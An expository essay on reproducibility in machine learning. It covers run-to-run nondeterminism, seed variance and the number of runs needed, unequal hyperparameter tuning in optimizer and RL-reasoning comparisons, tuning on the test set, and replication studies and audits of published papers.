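Repeated runs can also differ when a trained language model generates text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times. The model always picked the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in theory the answers should have been identical, but the lab got 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared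 later in the text.

Thinking Machines traced the differences to batch size. A server processes several requests together, and the number it handles at once affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines ruled out a common explanation, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave identical bits every time. With software that keeps the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model ran more slowly with this software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test of 1,000 requests.

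The effect on benchmark scores can be large. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points with changes in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation.

### A hundred runs of the same recipe

Researchers have known about seed effects for years. Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) is a well-known example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reviews other early work. In 2017, Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94 and 91.21. The system with the lower published score performed better over many seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the ranking of image classifiers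 often changes with the seed.

Pham and colleagues (2020) measured the two kinds of variation separately. Random choices in training changed accuracy by up to 10.8%, even after they excluded weak models. Hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. An overall score can hide such a change. If a task has 100 equally common classes, losing 52 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only about half a point.

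Most studies of this kind use three to ten seeds, which is too few to show how often a run goes badly wrong. Coakley and Gundersen used 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments, or 18,600 training runs. They kept the data splits, settings and software the same and switched on deterministic modes, so only the seed varied. The networks classified images in 28 experiments and forecast time series in the other 158, such as road traffic, weather and the temperature of electrical transformers.

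Some of the image results are below. ResNet is a standard type of image network, and the number after the name is how many layers it has. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst of 100 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19% | 0.22 | 1.18 |
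| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet-101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 | 9.02 |
| Pretrained vision transformer (ViT-B), Oxford Flowers | 99.56% | 0.18 | 0.88 |

ResNet-56 does better than ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by almost a percentage point on average. If both sets of results were normally distributed, ResNet-20 would still score higher in about one in eleven comparisons that used a single run of each.

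How much runs differ also depends on how long they train. The best and worst ResNet-20 runs on CIFAR-10 were 11 points apart after 10 epochs and 1.2 points apart after 200. This is a problem for search methods that eliminate configurations after a short run, because early scores depend much more on chance than final ones. But longer training doesn't always narrow the gap. For Autoformer, a forecasting network, the gap tripled between the first and tenth epochs on one dataset, while the average error got worse.

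Many statistical tests assume that results follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen checked 122 of their distributions with a standard test for this, and 71 failed (12 of 28 for images and 59 of 94 for forecasting). Most of the image failures were mild, while 37 of the forecasting distributions had clearly different shapes. The paper concludes that the evidence for systematic departures from a bell curve is specific to forecasting, because its criterion is whether more than half of the distributions fail. That is an odd criterion, because only about 5% would fail if every distribution were a bell curve, and 43% of the image distributions did.

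The worst runs are a bigger practical concern. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the results by more than one and a half times that half's width. If results followed a bell curve, about 0.35 runs in 100 would be outliers on the bad side. Image networks trained from scratch averaged 1.0 such runs in 100, and forecasting networks averaged 2.8. If one run in 100 is a bad outlier, a researcher who tries five seeds has a 95% chance of seeing none.

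Coakley and Gundersen describe such runs as a risk of catastrophic failure, but they count outliers relative to each model's own spread. NLinear, a very simple forecaster, had 14 bad outliers on one of the transformer datasets, yet its best and worst runs differed by only 0.0023 on an average error of 0.451, which nobody would notice in use. Autoformer had half as many outliers on another dataset, but its best and worst runs differed by 0.13 on an average error of 0.50, which could matter a great deal.

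Models that perform well on average are not reliably more stable across runs. For forecasting, models with lower average error also tended to vary less, with a correlation of 0.42. For images, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Coakley and Gundersen interpret this as no relationship, but 28 results are too few to show that. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.54, which includes the forecasting correlation.

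### Is the noise small beside real gains?

For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the evidence mostly supports the common view that seeds make only a small difference compared with the improvements people care about. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares four optimizers on a model with 125 million weights, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.006, while the closest two optimizers were 0.018 apart, and the ranking was the same for every seed.

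*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similar results for a model with 3 billion weights. It tests a method that trains the model on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points, but the method's gain over the baseline stayed between 1.7 and 1.9. But on one grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

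*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of repeated pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only outliers among the 50 runs were two of the ten at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in their loss. The experiment can't show whether this problem gets worse in still larger models.

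Models from different seeds also gave many different answers, even when their scores were similar. Their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally popular options, that means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time, so models with similar scores can still behave differently in use.

Results vary much more when researchers fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a small dataset. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each. They measured the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. When the task was to judge the sentiment of financial news, the scores of older statistical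 methods varied by 0.001 or less. The standard deviation was 0.11 for BERT, a widely used language model, and 0.21 for XLNet. Yuan and Zobel had seen papers claim improvements of less than 0.02.

They considered the objection that they hadn't tuned the models to each dataset, and replied that this would matter only if it were reasonable to pick a seed after seeing the results. This doesn't answer the objection, because a better learning rate might make the results vary less without anyone choosing a seed. Some models also seem to have failed to learn at all. On the fake news task, one RoBERTa model had exactly the average recall (0.50) and average precision (half its accuracy) that a program would get by always giving the more common of two answers. So the experiment shows that fine-tuning with standard settings can be very fragile, but not how much variation would remain after careful tuning.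 T5, another pretrained model, was already fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the one task where they tried it.

### The noise floor

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered seed noise only after blaming their training data for several weeks. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions had an accuracy of 76.5, slightly below the original model's 77.2. They built five more datasets, none of which helped, and then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed.

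The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The lowest-scoring run also left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its low score probably reflects formatting rather than reasoning.

The benchmark's usual error bar of ±3.4 points covers only the chance involved in which 1,000 questions the test contains, so it did not reflect the variation between training runs. Other results hardly depended on the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. One accuracy difference, of 6.9 points, also held up, because it came from a comparison of 15 separately trained models instead of a single run on each side.

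Three seeds were enough to show that there was a problem, but they give a very uncertain estimate of the noise. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7.

Scores can also vary when the same trained model is tested again. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models, each tested with 20 random seeds for choosing words. On small mathematics benchmarks, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. One of these benchmarks has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

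### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a method's accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Someone who trains it ten times and reports only the best run will, on average, report a score 0.46 points above the method's true mean. If an equally good baseline gets only one run, the new method will appear almost half a point better on average.

Now suppose the new method really is 0.2 points better, and nobody picks the best run. With one run each, the better method wins only about 68% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of runs that each method needs:

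n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the true gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.2, each method needs about 36 runs, for a total of about 72.

| True gap (points) | Runs per method, if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 2 |

The last two figures are slightly optimistic because the formula assumes that σ is already known. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so a field that competes over tenths of a point needs many runs. For gains of a full point, it is reasonable to reply that the noise is small, at least when σ is as low as 0.3.

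Using the same formula with a 90% chance of detection, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. Depending on where the true standard deviation falls in their interval, the larger effect could require as few as 3 seeds per method or as many as about 400.

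How much results change between runs also depends on the measure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines whether speech recognition works equally well for different groups of speakers. Detecting a difference of 0.5 with 80% power would require one seed for one fairness measure and 94 for another. The paper calls 94 seeds "more than anyone will train" and cautions that estimates from six runs are only rough.

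*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says a single seed is enough for measurements such as processing speed, where repeated timings of the same model show how much the result varies. It says more than one is needed to show a two-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning, and to support any claim that a method is stable, because stability varies with the seed.

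Variation between runs is hardest to measure in the largest models because few people can afford to train them even twice. The optimizer comparison repeated its runs at 125 million weights because doing so at 772 million would have cost too much. Its conclusion about the larger model therefore relies on the assumption that the noise doesn't grow much with size.

### Same seed, same number

Fixing the seed gives everyone the same result, but that result is still one draw from the distribution and may be lucky or unlucky. If two equally good methods both have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs and each is trained once, their scores will differ by at least 0.2 points about 64% of the time by chance alone.

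*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined the popular belief that the seed 42 works better than others and found that no seed was best across tasks.

Using the same seeds for both methods can help. If the two methods share starting weights and data order, some of the luck affects both equally and cancels out in the difference between them. That may be why the gain in the 3-billion-weight experiment varied by only 0.2 points while the baseline varied by 0.5. Finding out how much cancels still takes several seeds.

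Exact repetition also makes bugs easier to track down and can steady reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the model's answers while another calculates the updates. Because of rounding, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for each answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through, but it ran smoothly without the correction when the two programs' probabilities matched to the last bit. Large developers have taken an interest too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end.

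Getting identical results on different hardware is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs from one common type of layer on three generations of GPU. Donaghy and colleagues trained a whole language model, with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum and calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. On their full cluster, training ran about five times slower than with standard software.

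That project is meant for auditing. An outsider can check that the published data and recipe produced the published model, and that nobody added undisclosed examples to plant a backdoor. Such an audit can verify every step of the run, but it can't show how a second run with a different seed would have turned out.

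## Comparisons rerun with equal tuning

Random variation between runs can make either of two equally good methods look better, but unequal tuning favours the one that was tuned more, which is usually the new one.

Suppose that with randomly chosen settings, method A's accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 88% and 92%. Method B is more sensitive to its settings, and its accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80% and 94%. If researchers try n random settings and keep the best, that setting's accuracy will on average be n/(n + 1) of the way from the bottom of the method's range to the top.

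| Settings tried for each method | Best result for A, on average | Best result for B, on average | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 87.0% | A |
| 2 | 90.7% | 89.3% | A |
| 4 | 91.2% | 91.2% | tie |
| 20 | 91.8% | 93.3% | B |
| 100 | 92.0% | 93.9% | B |

Which method is better therefore depends on the tuning budget, even when both get the same one. Unequal budgets are more misleading. Suppose A's inventors try 20 settings for it but run B, the baseline, only once. They will typically report 91.8% for A and 87.0% for B, a gain of almost five points, even though A loses by 1.5 points when both get 20 trials. This can happen without dishonesty, because inventors keep adjusting their own method until it works and have less reason to do that for someone else's.

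Real optimizers also differ in how much they depend on tuning. AdamW is the usual choice for language models. Muon, a newer alternative, treats a layer's weights as one table instead of one by one, and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small language and image models with 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. They then calculated how well someone would do by trying only some of the 23. With one setting picked at random, each optimizer's validation loss (averaged over the training run) was worse than its own best by 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With ten settings, the gaps were 0.1% and 0.7%. With all 23, Muon led by only 3% to 4% on the language models, so a researcher who tried one setting for each optimizer could plausibly have found AdamW ahead there.

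Researchers in several fields have discovered late that their progress owed a lot to tuning. In 2018, Melis and colleagues tuned language models automatically and found that a standard older design, the LSTM, beat newer ones. In the same year, Lucic and colleagues found that most versions of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images, reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together.

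### Eleven optimizers for language models

Pretraining a large language model is so expensive that an optimizer that needed half the data would save a lot of money. Many papers have claimed a roughly twofold speedup over AdamW, yet most developers kept using AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak. Several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large a speedup as had been claimed for most of the new optimizers.

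One learning rate can matter this much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as computation grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that loss falls as computation to the power of −0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to about a 40% change in computation (2% divided by 0.05), so a slightly wrong learning rate for the baseline can make the optimizer compared with it seem much faster.

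Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights, training on 20 to 160 tokens of text per weight. They tuned in three phases.

In the first phase, they took one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid while holding the others at their current best, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. For AdamW, the search covered eight hyperparameters, including weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every update. In one example, the initial learning rate was already the best on the grid, but a longer warm-up (the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data.

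The second phase added six more combinations. To save computation, Wen and colleagues retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted across the first six, which meant four settings for AdamW and just the learning rate for Muon. In the third phase, they fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models. To check these predictions, they ran the full search once at that size for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

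They measured speedup in data. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion to get there, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and that was on the smallest models. The best ones all treat a layer's weights as a matrix, as Muon does. They include SOAP, which applies Adam after rotating the gradients so that they are less correlated. These optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, their slightly lower loss no longer improved results on ten standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%.

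Two of the original papers help to explain the gap between claims and measurements. The SOAP paper tuned AdamW separately, and the 1.4-fold speedup it claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper, which claimed a twofold speedup, also tuned AdamW's learning rate. But its software did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW, so the baseline was weak despite the tuning. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million weights.

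Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. SOAP lost its advantage over MARS when SOAP's learning rate was twice its best value. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because their ranking may change in the last part of training, when the learning rate falls.

The search changed one setting at a time, so it would miss pairs of changes that help only together, like those the best AI agent found in the speed contest described earlier. The threshold of 0.003 is also smaller than the differences between seeds in some similar models, so a few of the accepted improvements may have been luck. Neither weakness is large enough to explain the difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 2.

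Comparing optimizers on equal data instead of equal time also favors the matrix-based ones, whose steps take more computation. Wen and colleagues argue that good software keeps this overhead below 10%. Akhtar and colleagues used basic software, and Muon's optimizer step took more than half of the training time. In their tests, AdamW did better than Muon on both language models when the two had equal time. They caution that this ranking may not hold for larger models or better software.

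### Why careful comparisons still disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tuned just as thoroughly. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million weights, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. They agree with Wen and colleagues that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training. But at their largest model size, MARS and AdEMAMix, both derived from Adam, clearly performed best. Muon came behind them, and AdamW overtook SOAP in long runs.

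Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned mostly with batches of roughly 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour MARS and AdEMAMix because both reduce noise.

This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so the two studies can't contradict each other about it. AdEMAMix's lead inventor, Matteo Pagliardini, is a co-author of the benchmark it won. He probably knows better than most people how to tune it, though that doesn't show bias.

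For the 720-million-weight models, which used batches of a million tokens, Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they had carried over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, did not retune. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better at 520 million weights. They also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the layers that turn tokens into numbers. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by rerunning one study with the other's settings.

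Semenov and colleagues did run such a test on an older disagreement, about SOAP and AdamW. They trained a model with 583 million weights using settings common in popular training software: very little weight decay, an extra penalty term in the loss, and a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. SOAP's reported lead over AdamW depended on such settings, and AdamW did better when the researchers used their own.

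Qiu and colleagues dispute the claim that the advantage fades with size. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million weights, then used a rule derived from theory to adjust the settings for larger models. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. Without the adjustment, the advantage shrank rapidly. For Muon, the rule changes both the learning rate and the weight decay, and both changes mattered. At larger sizes, Wen and colleagues retuned only the learning rate for Muon, but they retuned weight decay for AdamW. That may have handicapped Muon, although their first phase found one value of weight decay that worked well enough for it in all six combinations.

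Wen and colleagues predicted from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. However, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker Nvidia, report in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights, of which 3 billion and 8 billion are active for any one token. This isn't a direct test of the prediction, because they used batches of at least 25 million tokens, far larger than in the other studies. They also used a rule to carry learning rates over from one optimizer to the other instead of tuning each separately. On benchmarks, the 72-billion-weight model trained with Muon scored higher than the one trained with AdamW at coding (63.5% against 59.0%) and lower at mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

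Sometimes it is the new method that gets too little tuning. In *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muon ran with learning rates that other researchers had chosen for AdamW, so the paper describes its results as a lower bound on Muon's potential. When *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the main learning rates separately for each optimizer, model size and amount of data, Muon's pretraining loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's for models with 60 million weights. Muon's advantage on small language models therefore looks real when data is the limiting factor. Researchers still dispute how much of that advantage remains in large models, and the answer seems to depend on how people choose the settings.

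### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In 2025, similar doubts arose about a popular method for improving the reasoning of language models. The model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the correct ones more likely. Dozens of groups reported gains on small models.

In studies of language model reasoning, the unequal treatment often came after training, in how researchers tested the models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that accuracy moved by up to 15 points with changes in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. For a fairer comparison, the paper retested released models on the same hardware and software, with the best temperature for each model and enough room for long answers.

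The table gives average accuracy (%) for some of the models with 1.5 billion weights. All the others started from the model in the first row. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 easier problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
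| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The reported gains of 10 to 15 points for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks almost entirely disappeared in the rerun. Of the nine variants built on the same base model, the study reports robust improvements only for DeepScaleR. Several others did better on the 2024 competition than on the 2025 one, which suggests overfitting to the older test.

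That verdict may be slightly harsh. STILL-3 scored 6 points more than the starting model on AIME 2024, which the study reports as no significant improvement. Single runs of either model varied by about 5 points, but each score is an average of ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is only about 2.3 points. On AIME 2025, though, the gain was just 1.7 points.

Reinforcement learning helped much more when it started from models that had only been through pretraining. One such model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500, but the version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 74.7%. The study reports one exception, Open Reasoner Zero, which it says beat its instruction-trained counterpart by large margins on every benchmark. The study's figures show this on five of the six benchmarks, but on Minerva, Open Reasoner Zero scored 31.6% and its counterpart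 34.9%.

Models trained a different way, on worked solutions written by larger models, kept their gains, including on the newer questions, which shows that the retest could detect real improvements. OpenThinker, for example, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at how many attempts each model gets. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of several answers is right, and give the new model more attempts than the old one. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, so extra attempts can raise its score even if it has learned nothing. When Tu and colleagues matched the number of attempts, prompts and test versions, several widely cited gains shrank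 substantially or disappeared.

Models can also score higher by guessing more. In a test of factual knowledge, an ordinary model with 14 billion weights left 1,136 questions unanswered, while one trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both answered, the model trained by reinforcement learning was slightly less accurate (10.0% against 12.5%). Tu and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning effective for tasks with checkable answers, and cite studies in which it seems to have taught models new abilities. These retests cover small open models, so they provide little evidence about the much longer training runs at the leading companies.

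Choosing a weak baseline can have the same effect as tuning one badly. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an add-on that appeared to improve a simple reinforcement learning method by 4 to 6 points over three seeds. The add-on made no measurable difference to GRPO, a stronger method (20.4% with it and 20.7% without). But with only five seeds, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.4 to +6.8 points, so a gain as large as the original is still possible.

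### Tuning on the test set

Some researchers choose their settings on the test set itself, which the usual rules forbid. An official example from PyTorch, a widely used training program, keeps the saved copy of the network that scores best on the same data used for the final result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much harm this does.

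They used five benchmarks, with eight network architectures for each. For every architecture, they split the data randomly 30 times and trained networks with 30 random configurations on each split, for a total of 36,000 networks. From each set of 30, they picked the network with the best validation score and the network with the best test score. The difference between their test scores is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

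The first two benchmarks in the table below involve recognizing simplified digits and small photographs. The other three involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The last two columns show how many of the eight architectures changed places in the ranking.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, lowest to highest (points) | Changed places when tuned on the test set alone | Changed places when all were |
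|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

When one architecture at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 moved up. When all were, only two changed rank, and the winner stayed the same on every benchmark. On the RTE benchmark, for example, BERT came fifth, at 67.9%, when no architecture was tuned on the test set. Tuning only BERT on the test set raised its score to 69.6%, enough for third place. Tuning its rivals the same way raised their scores by similar amounts, so BERT was fifth again.

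In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was also smaller than the variation between repetitions, measured as the standard deviation of the honest scores across all 30. Earlier work is consistent with this. Ben Recht, who co-wrote the alchemy speech, and his colleagues built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new sets, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

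This is reassuring for readers of old leaderboards, but it depends on equal tuning. Every architecture in the experiment got 30 trials. If one team tries 300 configurations and another tries three, the first gets a more inflated score as well as better settings, and the ranking can no longer be trusted. The search method also has to be the same. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, and they acknowledge that Bayesian optimization or a person making repeated adjustments might exploit the test set more.

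The results are also less reassuring when models perform similarly. On RTE, the inflation was 2.8 points for one network and 1.3 for another, so tuning both on the test set could reverse a true difference of one point. The ranks in the table are based on averages over 30 repetitions, more than most papers can run. In a single repetition, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. The CIFAR-10 result adds little because those networks were so far apart that even unfair tuning moved only one of them. The experiment also does not cover leakage, where test examples end up in the training data.

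A correct ranking is enough to choose between models, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough to use. On RTE, the weakest network had an error rate of 40.9% when tuned without the test set and 38.1% when tuned on it. Tuning the other seven networks on the test set as well does not correct the 38.1% figure.

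## Replications and audits of published papers

Most published results never get the thorough retesting that optimizers have had, so the evidence about the wider literature comes from checks that take less work. Researchers can rebuild a method from the paper's text, rerun the authors' released code, or audit the paper and code for the information a replicator would need. Rebuilding tests whether the paper describes the method well enough to reproduce it. Rerunning the code is easier, but it repeats any mistake the code contains.

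### Rebuilding and rerunning by hand

Edward Raff spent several years reimplementing machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He was significantly more likely to reproduce papers that stated their hyperparameters.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues consider Raff's 63.5% reproduction rate too high an estimate for the field as a whole. Raff chose papers relevant to a particular software library, so he worked mainly on statistical methods and probably got better with practice.

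In a study they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, then spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors. An experiment, meaning one method on one dataset, counted as reproduced if it gave identical results or led to the same conclusion. A paper counted as reproduced if every experiment they completed was reproduced, and as partly reproduced if only some were.

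| What the authors shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Replications at least partly succeeded much more often when code was available (86%) than when it wasn't (33%). Sharing code probably helps, but these samples are too small to show how much. The 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without.

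"Reproduced" also means less than it seems, because the team didn't count unfinished experiments against a paper. Of the six fully reproduced papers, the team completed every experiment for only one, which had a single experiment. Another qualified based on one of its ten experiments.

The most common problem was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which affected 12 papers. Problems with data were the most serious. In five cases the online dataset did not match the one in the paper, and in four the paper did not explain how the data was split. None of those papers could be reproduced even partly. Missing hyperparameters seemed to matter less than they had for Raff, since four of the six papers that left them out were at least partly reproduced, but six papers are too few to be sure.

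Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the code's documentation hardly matters as long as the authors share some code. Their data can't really show this, because the comparison mixes the benefit of sharing code with the harm of documenting it badly. A replicator can only notice an unspecified seed in code that the authors have released, and six of the seven replications with code succeeded. The sample also extends well beyond neural networks to include, for example, an optimization method modelled on bee colonies and XGBoost, which combines decision trees.

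Sharing code does not guarantee reproducibility either. In a study that Gundersen and colleagues cite, Arvan and colleagues reran eight language-processing papers with open code and data and reproduced only 25%.

### What papers report

In an older survey of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, authors had shared code for 6% of the papers and data for a third (cited in Ravi, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*).

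Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%. The share that used open datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with both from 11% to 64%.

Coakley and colleagues estimate from these figures that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied the rates from the replication study above and did not rerun any of the 56,800 papers. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data, and 27% had open data only, so the estimate is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. The remaining 9% used private data and add nothing to the total. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and the low ends of the two confidence intervals would give 35%,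 the high ends 78%.

Released code can be incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what a paper describes and what its code does. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones also count as errors.

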